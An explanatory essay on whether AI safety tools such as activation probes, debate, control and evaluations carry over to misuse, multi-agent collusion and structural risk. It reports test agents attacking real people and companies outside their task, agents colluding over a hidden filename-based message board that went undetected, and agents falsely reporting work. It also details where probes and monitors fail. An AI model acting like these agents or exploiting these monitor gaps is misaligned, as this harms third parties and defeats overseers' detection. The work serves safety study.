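# Do safety tools built for one AI system also work against misuse, collusion and structural failures?

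## The tools, the risks and what it means for a tool to transfer

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and generate text, and agents, which are language models with access to tools like a web browser or a command line. Researchers have mostly designed and tested safety methods on one model or agent at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still build and test systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact.

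Many of these single-system tools grew out of the worry that a model might knowingly act against the people who made it. But harm can also arise when a person uses a model to hurt someone, when several agents cooperate where the rules require them to compete, or when many systems that each work as intended interact in ways that make a market go wrong. Researchers disagree about how much the existing tools help in these cases, though some of the disagreement disappears once they specify which tool, which harm and what kind of help they mean.

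### Four families of tools

Interpretability covers methods for finding out what a model represents or computes internally. The simplest of these for catching bad behaviour is the activation probe. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes that list at every layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and gives a score for one chosen property.

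Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to pick out requests for help with cyberattacks. The team ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model and recorded the activations at a middle layer. In the most basic kind of probe, a learned list of weights w multiplies the activations x of each token, and the probe averages the results over all n tokens:

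score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Training adjusts the weights until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. The operator then chooses a threshold, and a prompt that scores above it triggers an action, such as blocking the answer. This adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

Scalable oversight deals with work that people cannot judge unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, gives the example of a person trying to rate a move by the Go program AlphaGo. It proposes using AI systems to explain and criticise AI work. In one setup it describes, two copies of a model face a human judge, and training rewards each copy for pointing out flaws in the other's answers. If one copy's answer contains a subtle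 error that the judge would have missed, the other should find and explain it. This gives the judge more information. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge who would otherwise see only a problem and a proposed answer also sees a critic's argument.

How much debate helps depends on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges gave the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance.

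The safeguards in AI control are meant to limit the damage even if training has failed and the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues borrow the idea from computer security, where a firm may have to plan for an insider it does not trust. The firm gives the insider narrow permissions and logs what he does. For an AI system, Shah and colleagues add layered monitoring, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that uses more.

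The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently had to tighten such limits around its own tests. During one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI responded by pausing its riskiest tests, restricting internet access, monitoring tests in real time and reconsidering how it designs them. Restricting access and monitoring agents can work even when no one knows why the agents misbehaved, which is one reason to think control might carry over to other risks.

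Evaluation, the last family, means testing a model. A capability test measures what the model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended computer network whose designers had planted no way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects their underlying ability, not what the public could get from them.

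A propensity test measures what a model tends to do without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside a simulated cybersecurity exercise. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A high score on a test of hacking capability is a reason to worry about malicious users, while a high score on this propensity test is a reason to worry about the model itself.

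### Who the adversary is

Shah and colleagues take a similar approach in Google DeepMind's plan. They group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from those against a hostile machine.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, who deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might get the system's help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might, for instance, confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that withstand human scrutiny.

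"Knowingly" is used broadly here. Harm counts as misalignment if its cause is something in the model or its training that the designers would not endorse, even if the model could not describe that cause. A loan-scoring model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, and so is a chatbot that flatters its users. If a chatbot jokes about death because it doesn't know the user is at a funeral, the harm is not misalignment, because the cause lies outside the system.

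The funeral joke is an example of what the plan calls a mistake, a short run of outputs that causes harm without the system knowing it would. A more serious example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Mistakes involve no adversary, and Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them through testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on an agent's actions.

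Structural risks have no adversary either. These are harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This definition already rules out any remedy confined to one system. The harms also build up slowly enough that someone could, in principle, step in. One example is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities. The plan leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot supply alone.

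The plan acknowledges that the four areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. But according to Shah and colleagues, an investigator can in principle assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, while assessing the other three areas requires looking at the setting in which people use it. This difference makes single-system tools naturally suited to misalignment, and it is the main reason to doubt that they will work as well in the other areas.

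Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents further, into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. The report's example is an experiment with two language models in simulated traffic. One had been trained to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Although each model followed its own rule correctly, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

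Conflict, in the report's broad sense, happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Overuse of a shared resource is the standard example. In simulations the report cites, 15 language models managed a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

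Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible for the agents, or the rules the agents operate under, do not permit. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. It is hard to say that such simple programs intended anything, so collusion is difficult to place among Google DeepMind's four areas. It is misuse if a person tells the agents to collude, and misalignment if the agents know that their developers would object. It looks more like a structural risk if independent programs arrive at high prices while each does what its owner asked.

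### How to read a detector's score

Much of the evidence about these tools consists of detector scores, and the same detector can do very well on one measure and poorly on another.

A detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three bad cases 9, 8 and 5 points, and four harmless ones 7, 4, 3 and 2. There are twelve ways to pair a bad case with a harmless one, and the bad case scores higher in every pair except 5 and 7. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

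AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who runs a detector has to choose one. With a threshold of 7.5 points, this detector catches two of the three bad cases, a recall of 67%, and raises no false alarms. At 4.5 points it catches all three, but it also flags the harmless case with 7 points, so the false-alarm rate is one in four, or 25%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, not the share of alarms that are false. The difference matters a great deal when harm is rare. If ten of 10,000 conversations are bad, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches five of them and flags about a hundred harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twenty is real. On a service with millions of users, even a 1% rate may produce more alarms than the staff can check.

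Researchers often report a detector's practical value as its recall at 1% false alarms. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) defines this as the share of bad cases that raise an alarm when the threshold allows at most one false alarm per hundred harmless cases. Estimating it takes many harmless cases, because with only thirty, a single false alarm is already a rate of 3.3%.

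*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most false reports when few false alarms are allowed. The study had AI agents carry out everyday office and shopping tasks under pressure, and trained a probe to spot the runs in which an agent told the user something that the record of its actions contradicted. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 7 of the 37 false reports (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and all of them at 5%.

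Even these figures slightly overstate the probe's performance, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn of the agent's work, and a run lasted 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in roughly 15% of harmless runs of that length.

### Three kinds of transfer

A tool transfers if it is useful in a setting it wasn't built for. The strongest version of the claim is that a trained detector works unchanged, which would mean nobody needs examples of the new harm in advance. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committee meetings in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They applied the probes, with no further training, to blackjack games in which colluding players signalled information about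 the cards. On each of four models, their best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The detectors transferred only partly to other simulations, in which agents colluded without instructions.

Trained detectors can fail on much smaller changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even with the same model and the same kind of harm. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) concluded that one probe does not work for every type of deception. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight improved it by 0.108.

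A weaker claim is that the method transfers after some adaptation, which often means retraining. The recipe that researchers use to train probes for deception also works with examples of cyberattack requests, and Google has deployed the resulting probes in Gemini. Adaptation can also mean regrouping, as when Rose and colleagues put a probe on every agent and combined the scores into one verdict on the group. Unlike with a single model, they had to choose how to combine scores without knowing which agents collude or how many. They knew of no rule that is best in every case, and none of those they tried was best on all tasks. Transferring a method also requires someone to collect examples of the new harm first, which isn't necessary when a tool transfers unchanged.

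The third possibility is that a tool helps only indirectly, by making another remedy workable. Shah and colleagues claim only this kind of help for structural risks. They argue that better techniques for training a model towards a chosen target would allow governments to regulate models by loosely worded standards. A law that requires models to treat customers fairly is not much use if no developer knows how to train a model to do so. The benefit then depends on whether a government passes and enforces the law, which AUROC cannot measure.

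Given these distinctions, the claim "activation probes can detect collusion" is true in one sense and false in another. Mohsin and Rahman ran simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a private instruction to steer the vote towards the wrong option. In earlier tests of this kind, every instructed agent colluded and no honest agent had an instruction, and the probes separated the two groups almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction with a note saying they had decided against it, and these agents refused to take part. The published probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers was 0.46, no better than guessing.

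The probe is good at detecting agents that have been told to collude, but it can't identify which of them agreed. An operator could still use it to check whether someone has slipped a secret instruction into a system, but not to shut down only the agents that chose to collude. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely. It distinguished those that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, even after the instruction was removed from the text that the model processed. The method therefore partly worked for detecting the decision to collude, but only after retraining, since the original probe failed at this task.

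## The case that the tools are general and the case that they are not

Mohsin and Rahman could detect an agent's decision to collude only after they had trained a new probe. That result fits both the view that safety tools built for one AI system are general and the view that they are not. On the first view, the retraining was routine. On the second, collecting the right examples was most of the work, and every new kind of harm will need its own tool. Researchers have debated versions of these views since at least 2020, mostly in long reports and forum posts.

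The argument that the tools are general has four steps:

1. Every group of AI systems consists of individual systems.
2. Most harmful behaviour by a group passes through a decision that at least one of those systems makes.
3. Tools that reveal or shape such decisions therefore reduce the harm that groups do.
4. Systems that reliably do what their users want can also help people negotiate and govern, which reduces harms that no single decision causes.

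These steps come from several authors, who wrote mostly about alignment. Alignment is the attempt to get an AI system to do what a person or organisation wants. Scalable oversight and interpretability both serve that aim.

Critics reply that a group can have properties that none of its members has, so checking each member may miss the danger. They add that the adversary in misuse is a person and that structural harm has no adversary, so a tool that detects bad intent in a model may miss both. Finally, adapting a tool to groups can take so much new data, design and testing that the result is in effect a new tool.

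### One system becomes many

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. It sorts uses of AI by how many people hand over a task and how many systems receive it, from single/single delegation, where one person (or an organisation united enough to count as one) relies on one system, to multi/multi delegation, where many people rely on many systems.

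Critch and Krueger expected the single/single case not to last, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one person can make good use of a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. The company that built it can earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now sell competing systems and run many copies of each, as the thesis predicted.

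Critch and Krueger still describe alignment as the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, and they expect research on one person and one system to improve the understanding of larger groups. But they doubt that success with one system settles what success would mean for many. A set of systems could count as aligned because each serves its own user, or because their combined effect serves everyone. For example, two trading programs might each serve their own firm faithfully but together wreck the market both firms depend on.

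A defender can grant this and still insist that the members matter, since a group of unreliable systems is unlikely to be safe. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, calculated how reliable they would have to be. Suppose AI systems carry out N operations, such as taking over a task from a person or building another AI system, and each operation avoids catastrophe with probability p. If the operations are independent, then

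chance that all N are safe = p^N

For a million operations to have even a 55% chance of all going right, the probability p that any one goes right must be about 0.9999994. If one operation in a million fails on average, the chance that all go right drops to 37%.

This is a good reason to make each system extremely reliable, but that reliability is hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6 per million, a tester would need about five million runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and Critch points out that the setting keeps changing, so an operation that was safe the first thousand times under controlled conditions may not be safe the next million times.

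It is also doubtful that agents fail independently. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warned in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that many copies of a model may fail together if something in a shared environment, such as a company's code base, sets them off. For a given failure rate per operation, this correlation makes it more likely that nothing fails. But when something does fail, thousands of agents may fail at once, and testing agents one at a time measures the failure rate but not the correlation.

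### Whether the harm passes through a decision

A tool built for one AI system can help against a group only if some member does something the tool can recognise. Collusion often meets this condition, at least among agents that reason in words. Anderson recounts an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests and coordinated through a hidden message board. In its written reasoning, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

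Anderson takes the incident as a sign that safety in single agents often doesn't carry over to groups. But he notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for those tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a monitor that read each agent separately would have missed it. The reasoning Anderson quotes suggests that such a monitor might well have raised an alarm.

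Misuse also involves a decision by the model, because it has to respond to the malicious request, but it may be unable to tell that request from an honest one. In a case that Anderson also cites, a hacking group split its campaign into steps that looked harmless and gave them to separate copies of Claude, Anthropic's model. The hackers had the bad intent, so a probe for bad intent in the model might have found nothing in any copy.

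In structural cases, the danger of a decision may depend on what somebody else does. Critch and Krueger imagine a group that runs a powerful system for managing machine-learning projects. The system lacks one ability it would need to become unstoppable. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm, which the system finds and uses to gain the missing ability. Neither group alone is responsible for the dangerous system that results.

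A defender may answer that the system still chose to adopt the algorithm, and that a monitor could have flagged that choice. But the monitor would have had to recognise that the algorithm was dangerous in combination with this system, which no one could learn by studying either alone. So even when harm results from a decision, knowing this may be of little help to someone monitoring for it.

Critch expects harms from interaction to become pressing soon after companies deal with the harms that one system causes by itself. An agent that deals with other agents has to spend effort predicting them, which leaves less for considering bystanders. Courts also find it easier to define and punish a harm when one party is clearly responsible.

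Safety tools built for one system might still reduce structural risk if every system had them, because the definition of structural risk does not rule out a remedy that changes every system at once. If every trading program had a reliable limit on how fast it could sell, no single limit would stop a crash, but all of them together might. Each limit would be a single-system tool, though someone would need to know the market well enough to set it and have the authority to impose it on every firm.

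### When an adapted tool becomes a new one

Critch, one of the critics, gives single-system tools strong support. He scored ten research areas on how helpful further work in each would be for preventing AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction, though he called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Simplest setting it applies to | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One person, one system | 8 |
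| Accountability in machine learning | Many people, many systems | 8 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Many people, one system | 7 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Many people, one system | 6 |
| Human–robot interaction | One person, one system | 6 |
| Side-effect minimisation | One person, one system | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | No people, one system | 3 |
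| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents by trial and error) | No people, many systems | 2 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | One person, one system | 1 |
| Robustness to conditions unlike those in training | No people, one system | 1 |

The scores don't rise with the number of AI systems. Interpretability shares the top score, while multi-agent reinforcement learning gets only 2. Critch expects companies to use multi-agent training mainly to run fleets of fast-moving agents, and he worries that it could help machines collude and leave people out. He assumes that anyone may use research results, so his scores depend heavily on who is likely to want those results.

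Interpretability does well because it makes developers less likely to misjudge what they have built and easier to hold to account, perhaps before any harm occurs. Critch suspects it will matter most between rival companies or countries, which may find it easier to cooperate and to sign treaties about their AI systems if they can see how those systems work. He points to game theory work in which players who are partly transparent to one another cooperate more readily.

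That would make a single-system tool useful for a group problem, though only indirectly, since the rivals would have to let each other look. Critch stresses a narrow sense of interpretability, which he associates with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system's reasoning has a structure that people can follow without extra work. The score therefore doesn't apply directly to activation probes either, because they are used on models that nobody designed in that way.

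In *Why multi-agent safety is important* (2022), Akbir argues that tools built for one agent would work less well among many. The post compares a newly released AI system to a child who starts school with exactly her parents' values. Preserving those values is hard even in a class of one, and in a class of thirty the other children influence her too.

Part of the case against generality is that old problems get harder when other agents are present. Developers can test how a system copes with unfamiliar situations by searching for inputs that make it fail. With several agents, the search has to cover combinations of situations and the other agents' behaviour. That behaviour must also be plausible. Searching only for whatever hurts the system most tends to produce opponents that never cooperate, and real agents may not be like that.

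Interpretability also gets harder when agents develop their own way of communicating, because an investigator first has to notice that their messages contain something new. By contrast, an investigator who asks why a model thinks a picture shows a hot dog, to use Akbir's example, already knows which decision to explain. A developer that can inspect only its own agent also has only half of the conversation. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the worry that such communication could go unnoticed. According to Anderson, the agents used filenames to set up their message board, and OpenAI once cleared the board without detecting it.

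Akbir also describes problems that don't arise with one agent. A child who gets wet in the playground needs to know whether it is raining or another child has a water pistol, because she could talk another child into stopping. An AI system likewise has to work out which parts of its surroundings are agents it could influence. In simulated games, agents that learn by trial and error often end up defecting against each other and rarely stop.

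The remedies Akbir considers all have drawbacks. Outside bodies can impose rules, but they usually do so after the damage is done, and agents still have reasons to cheat. Developers can train agents to be altruistic, but this leaves them open to exploitation. They can also train an agent to influence how other agents learn, but at the time this worked only if the agent knew the others' parameters or learning method. These remedies all go beyond making one agent do what its user wants.

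Imitation is the most troubling of the new problems. Suppose a nearly aligned agent meets one that produces more energy but damages the environment. The first agent copies its more successful neighbour a little, and the change is small enough to pass a daily check. The neighbour also copies the first agent, and both gradually drift far from where they started, though nobody has retrained them.

This story depends on the standard shifting along with the agents. A developer could catch the drift by repeating the first day's test every day, as long as the test covered the behaviour in question, and that would be an ordinary single-system evaluation. Evidence that bad behaviour spreads this way is also limited. Anderson thinks the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them an excuse more than a motive. He also cites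 an experiment in which Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to mitigate for now, though he adds that such spread may be hard to simulate realistically.

How much work the old tool saves is a more useful question than whether the adapted tool is still the same tool, which can easily become a quarrel over words. For example, the collusion detectors of Rose and colleagues combine scores from a probe on each agent. If a team that already has single-model probes can build such a detector in a week and a team without them needs a year, most of the tool has transferred. Very little has transferred if both teams need the same new simulations, labels and tests.

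Anderson expects that many current techniques for monitoring, evaluation and alignment "will not naively extend" to several agents. He does not expect them to work unchanged, but he does not rule out that developers can adapt them.

### Whether aligned systems would help people govern

In the comments under Critch's post, Paul Christiano questioned the idea that alignment does little for anyone beyond the single user. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021). He wrote that a company or government can use an aligned system just as a person can, relying on its existing procedures to decide what it wants. He added that systems that each represent one person can take part in markets or democracies on that person's behalf.

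Critch warned that widespread use of aligned AI would make society too complicated for people to follow. Christiano replied that AI systems could represent people's interests in understanding and changing society, which looked to him like another case of aligning one system with one user.

Critch answered that giving everyone more power to get what they want does not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society, meaning that other people can see what the systems are doing and that it is fair and beneficial. Without this, he expected disputes over the systems to cause political instability. In his estimate, the largest share of the risk of an AI catastrophe came from problems other than misaligned individual systems.

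Interpretability could provide some of the openness Critch asked for, so he and Christiano disagreed more about whom the tools should serve than about whether they would be useful.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, wrote that AI might be aligned with nobody, with a small group that abuses its power, or with society as a whole. Christiano asked why a group that had already gained so much power would adopt a technique for sharing it, a question that also applies to methods designed for many users. Kosoy replied that serving everyone poses technical problems of its own. Someone has to decide how to combine people's wishes before a system acts on them, and a powerful system may amplify any flaw in that choice. If there are only a few such systems, whoever takes control of them gains enormous power. Kosoy agreed that politicians would still have to put any solution into practice.

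The commenter Nisan suggested that work on agents for one user might lead to tools for several. Once developers know how to build an agent that does what one person wants, they could, for example, build one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. Nisan added that careless alignment might not be good enough for this. Daniel Filan thought that if aligning powerful systems is as hard as many researchers fear, solutions to alignment are necessary but not sufficient for avoiding catastrophe.

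Rohin Shah, also commenting on Critch's post, argued that the tools could help indirectly. He expected most demands on AI developers to involve a vague property, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers have to work out which behaviours have the property, train a system to behave that way and make sure that it still does in new situations. He thought this could work within a decade for a rule that AI systems should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

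Shah later made a similar argument as first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which describes much of its technical work as also relevant to structural risks. Shah and Anderson could both be right, because a technique can help a regulator even if it doesn't work unchanged on a group of agents.

Critch accepts that technical research can make regulation easier. Lawmakers are reluctant to demand what companies can call impossible, so a researcher who shows that a demand is feasible makes it easier to impose. But he expects interpretability, fairness and methods for collective decisions to help more in this way than preference learning does.

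Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, doubted that a lack of tools was holding regulation back. Regulators of medical devices already require companies to document every step of development and quality control. They can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that regulators could treat powerful AI systems the same way without any advance in interpretability. If he is right, a tool deserves credit for better regulation only where the lack of that tool was holding regulation back.

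How much governance can achieve also depends on speed. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as an encouraging precedent. Countries agreed in 1987 to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their discouraging examples include the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms used by competing firms. They also imagine half of humanity suddenly thinking a thousand times faster, so that 14 years' worth of thinking takes about five days.

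Christiano's argument therefore works best if institutions also use AI to keep pace with everyone else. Critch did not believe existing legal norms were ready for a global economy full of powerful aligned systems. He also did not want to leave the design of new institutions to future AI, because people would then be less able to check whether its answers were reasonable.

### Whether safety research mainly brings deployment forward

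Critch had another reason for his low scores. If companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough, research that makes systems reliable sooner mostly leads to earlier releases. Governments then have less time to agree on treaties, and everyone has less time to prepare for many powerful systems interacting. Critch and Krueger had already distinguished the benefits of research from those of deployment. Work on single systems helps researchers understand groups of systems, but it can also cause harm if companies release the systems before anyone knows how they will interact.

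Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. To see why this matters, suppose a system starts with 2 points each for reliability and speed and gains a point a year in both. In Critch's model, the company releases it when reliability reaches 5, which takes three years. If safety research adds 2 points of reliability at the start, the company releases it after one year, still with a reliability of 5.

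In Christiano's model, the company releases the system when the two scores add up to 10. Without the extra research, the release also comes after three years, with reliability at 5. With the research, it comes after two years, with reliability at 6. The research brings the release forward in both models, but it makes the released system more reliable only in Christiano's.

Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Neither offered data. Nisan raised a different doubt, that a system might pass a company's internal review and provoke no immediate lawsuits without being aligned well enough to be safe. Markets left alone would then supply too little alignment, and extra research could improve something that the company's own threshold does not measure.

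The objection applies to interpretability as well. Critch expected many companies to use it to speed up product development. Critch and Krueger warn that better tools for understanding AI could allow engineers to build much more complex systems, which might then be too complex for the tools. A good misuse detector could have a similar effect, because it removes a reason to hold back a model that is skilled at hacking. But none of this is evidence that a tool fails with groups of AI systems, and the objection assumes that the tool works well enough for companies to rely on it.

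### What evidence would count for each side

A developer could test whether a tool is general by training a detector only on single agents, fixing its threshold and then running it on groups of agents. The most convincing result would be high recall with few false alarms, even when some of the agents were told to collude and refused. If the detector needs retraining, the developer should compare it with a method designed for groups from the start, using the same number of examples and computing power. If the adapted detector did as well with less work, that would be evidence against the claim that adapting a tool amounts to reinventing it.

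The strongest evidence for the critics would be cases in which a group of agents causes harm although every member passes the best available individual check, even in hindsight. If investigators find a warning in one agent's records, the monitor was too weak or nobody was paying attention. If they find none, but a method that examines the whole group detects the harm, the problem was checking agents one by one. Real incidents can provide this evidence only if the usual safeguards were running, and they were not during the Hugging Face attack.

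Researchers could test single-system tools against structural harm by running two versions of a simulated market. In one, they would give every trading program the same safeguard. In the other, they would change only the market's rules. If the safeguard prevents as many crashes as the new rules, single-system tools can do more about structural harm than the critics expect. If only the new rules prevent crashes, the critics are right about that market.

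Evidence about governance has to come from regulation itself. A new tool would support the defence if it let a regulator impose a requirement that companies had called impossible. Holtman's doubt is justified if audits and paperwork give the same protection. The argument about deployment depends on what companies do after safety research succeeds. Critch is right if they release systems sooner at the same level of reliability, and Christiano is right if those systems are also more reliable.

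## Reading a model's internals to catch misuse

Researchers first used activation probes to find out what information a model's layers contain. Alignment researchers adapted them to detect deception, and Google and Anthropic have since built probes to catch people who want a model's help with cyberattacks or weapons. Misuse detection is a good test of whether an alignment tool works beyond its original purpose, because the adversary is now the user rather than the model.

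### Building and running a probe

To build a probe, a developer collects conversations and labels each one as harmful or harmless. The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues, who built Google's probes, included harmless questions that look suspicious, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without such examples, a probe might learn to flag every mention of hacking.

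The developer then records the model's activations for every conversation. A linear probe averages the weighted activations over all tokens, adds a constant and converts the resulting score s into an estimated probability of harm, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant to lower a penalty, without changing the model itself. If p is the probability the probe gives that a conversation is harmful, the penalty is usually −ln p for a harmful conversation and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest penalties. For a harmful conversation, the penalty is 0.7 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%.

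The developer then sets the threshold on conversations left out of training. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. They weighted a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and almost all Gemini users are harmless. A false alarm on a question about security counted one twenty-fifth as much as one on everyday traffic.

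An alarm can block the answer or trigger a closer check, and accuracy alone isn't enough to decide which is better. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could still make outcomes worse when it was allowed to intervene.

### From the model's intent to the user's

A deception probe needs labels that depend on what the model believes. For example, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on a test in which a model is asked a factual question neutrally and then pressured to give a false answer. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, because a wrong answer isn't a lie if the model doesn't know the right one. The labels for a misuse probe depend on what the user wants, which an expert can often tell from the prompt.

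There is little reason to expect a probe trained to detect deception to catch misuse, because misuse probes are trained on different labels. Suppose a user openly asks for malware and the model writes it. The model has deceived nobody, so a good deception probe should give a low score and a good misuse probe a high one. If a coding agent falsely tells an honest user that it ran tests, the scores should be reversed. The method can still be reused, including the software for recording activations and the ways of combining scores from many tokens.

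Both kinds of probe can only detect what the model represents. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception that outperformed every text monitor limited to an agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. But these probes can be no more accurate than the model's beliefs. Misuse probes are similarly limited. If a security tester and a thief send the same conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, so the probe gives them the same score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation, such as proof of who the user works for.

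### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on data that differed from the training data in various ways. The simplest probe, which averages over all tokens, failed almost completely on attacks hidden in very long prompts. The table compares this probe with the design they selected for further tests and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to classify the same prompts.

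| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
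| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and the team built the long attacks similarly. In a prompt of that length, a short harmful request hardly affects the average score per token. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.999.

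One remedy is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. But every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and uses the highest of these averages.

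A probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34% of the long attacks and flagging 1.17% of the long harmless prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much. A better design therefore provided much of the benefit of training on long prompts, though attacks that build up over several turns remained a weakness.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the two. They used the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high and sent the rest of the prompts to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. The combination can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the exact ranking.

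### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

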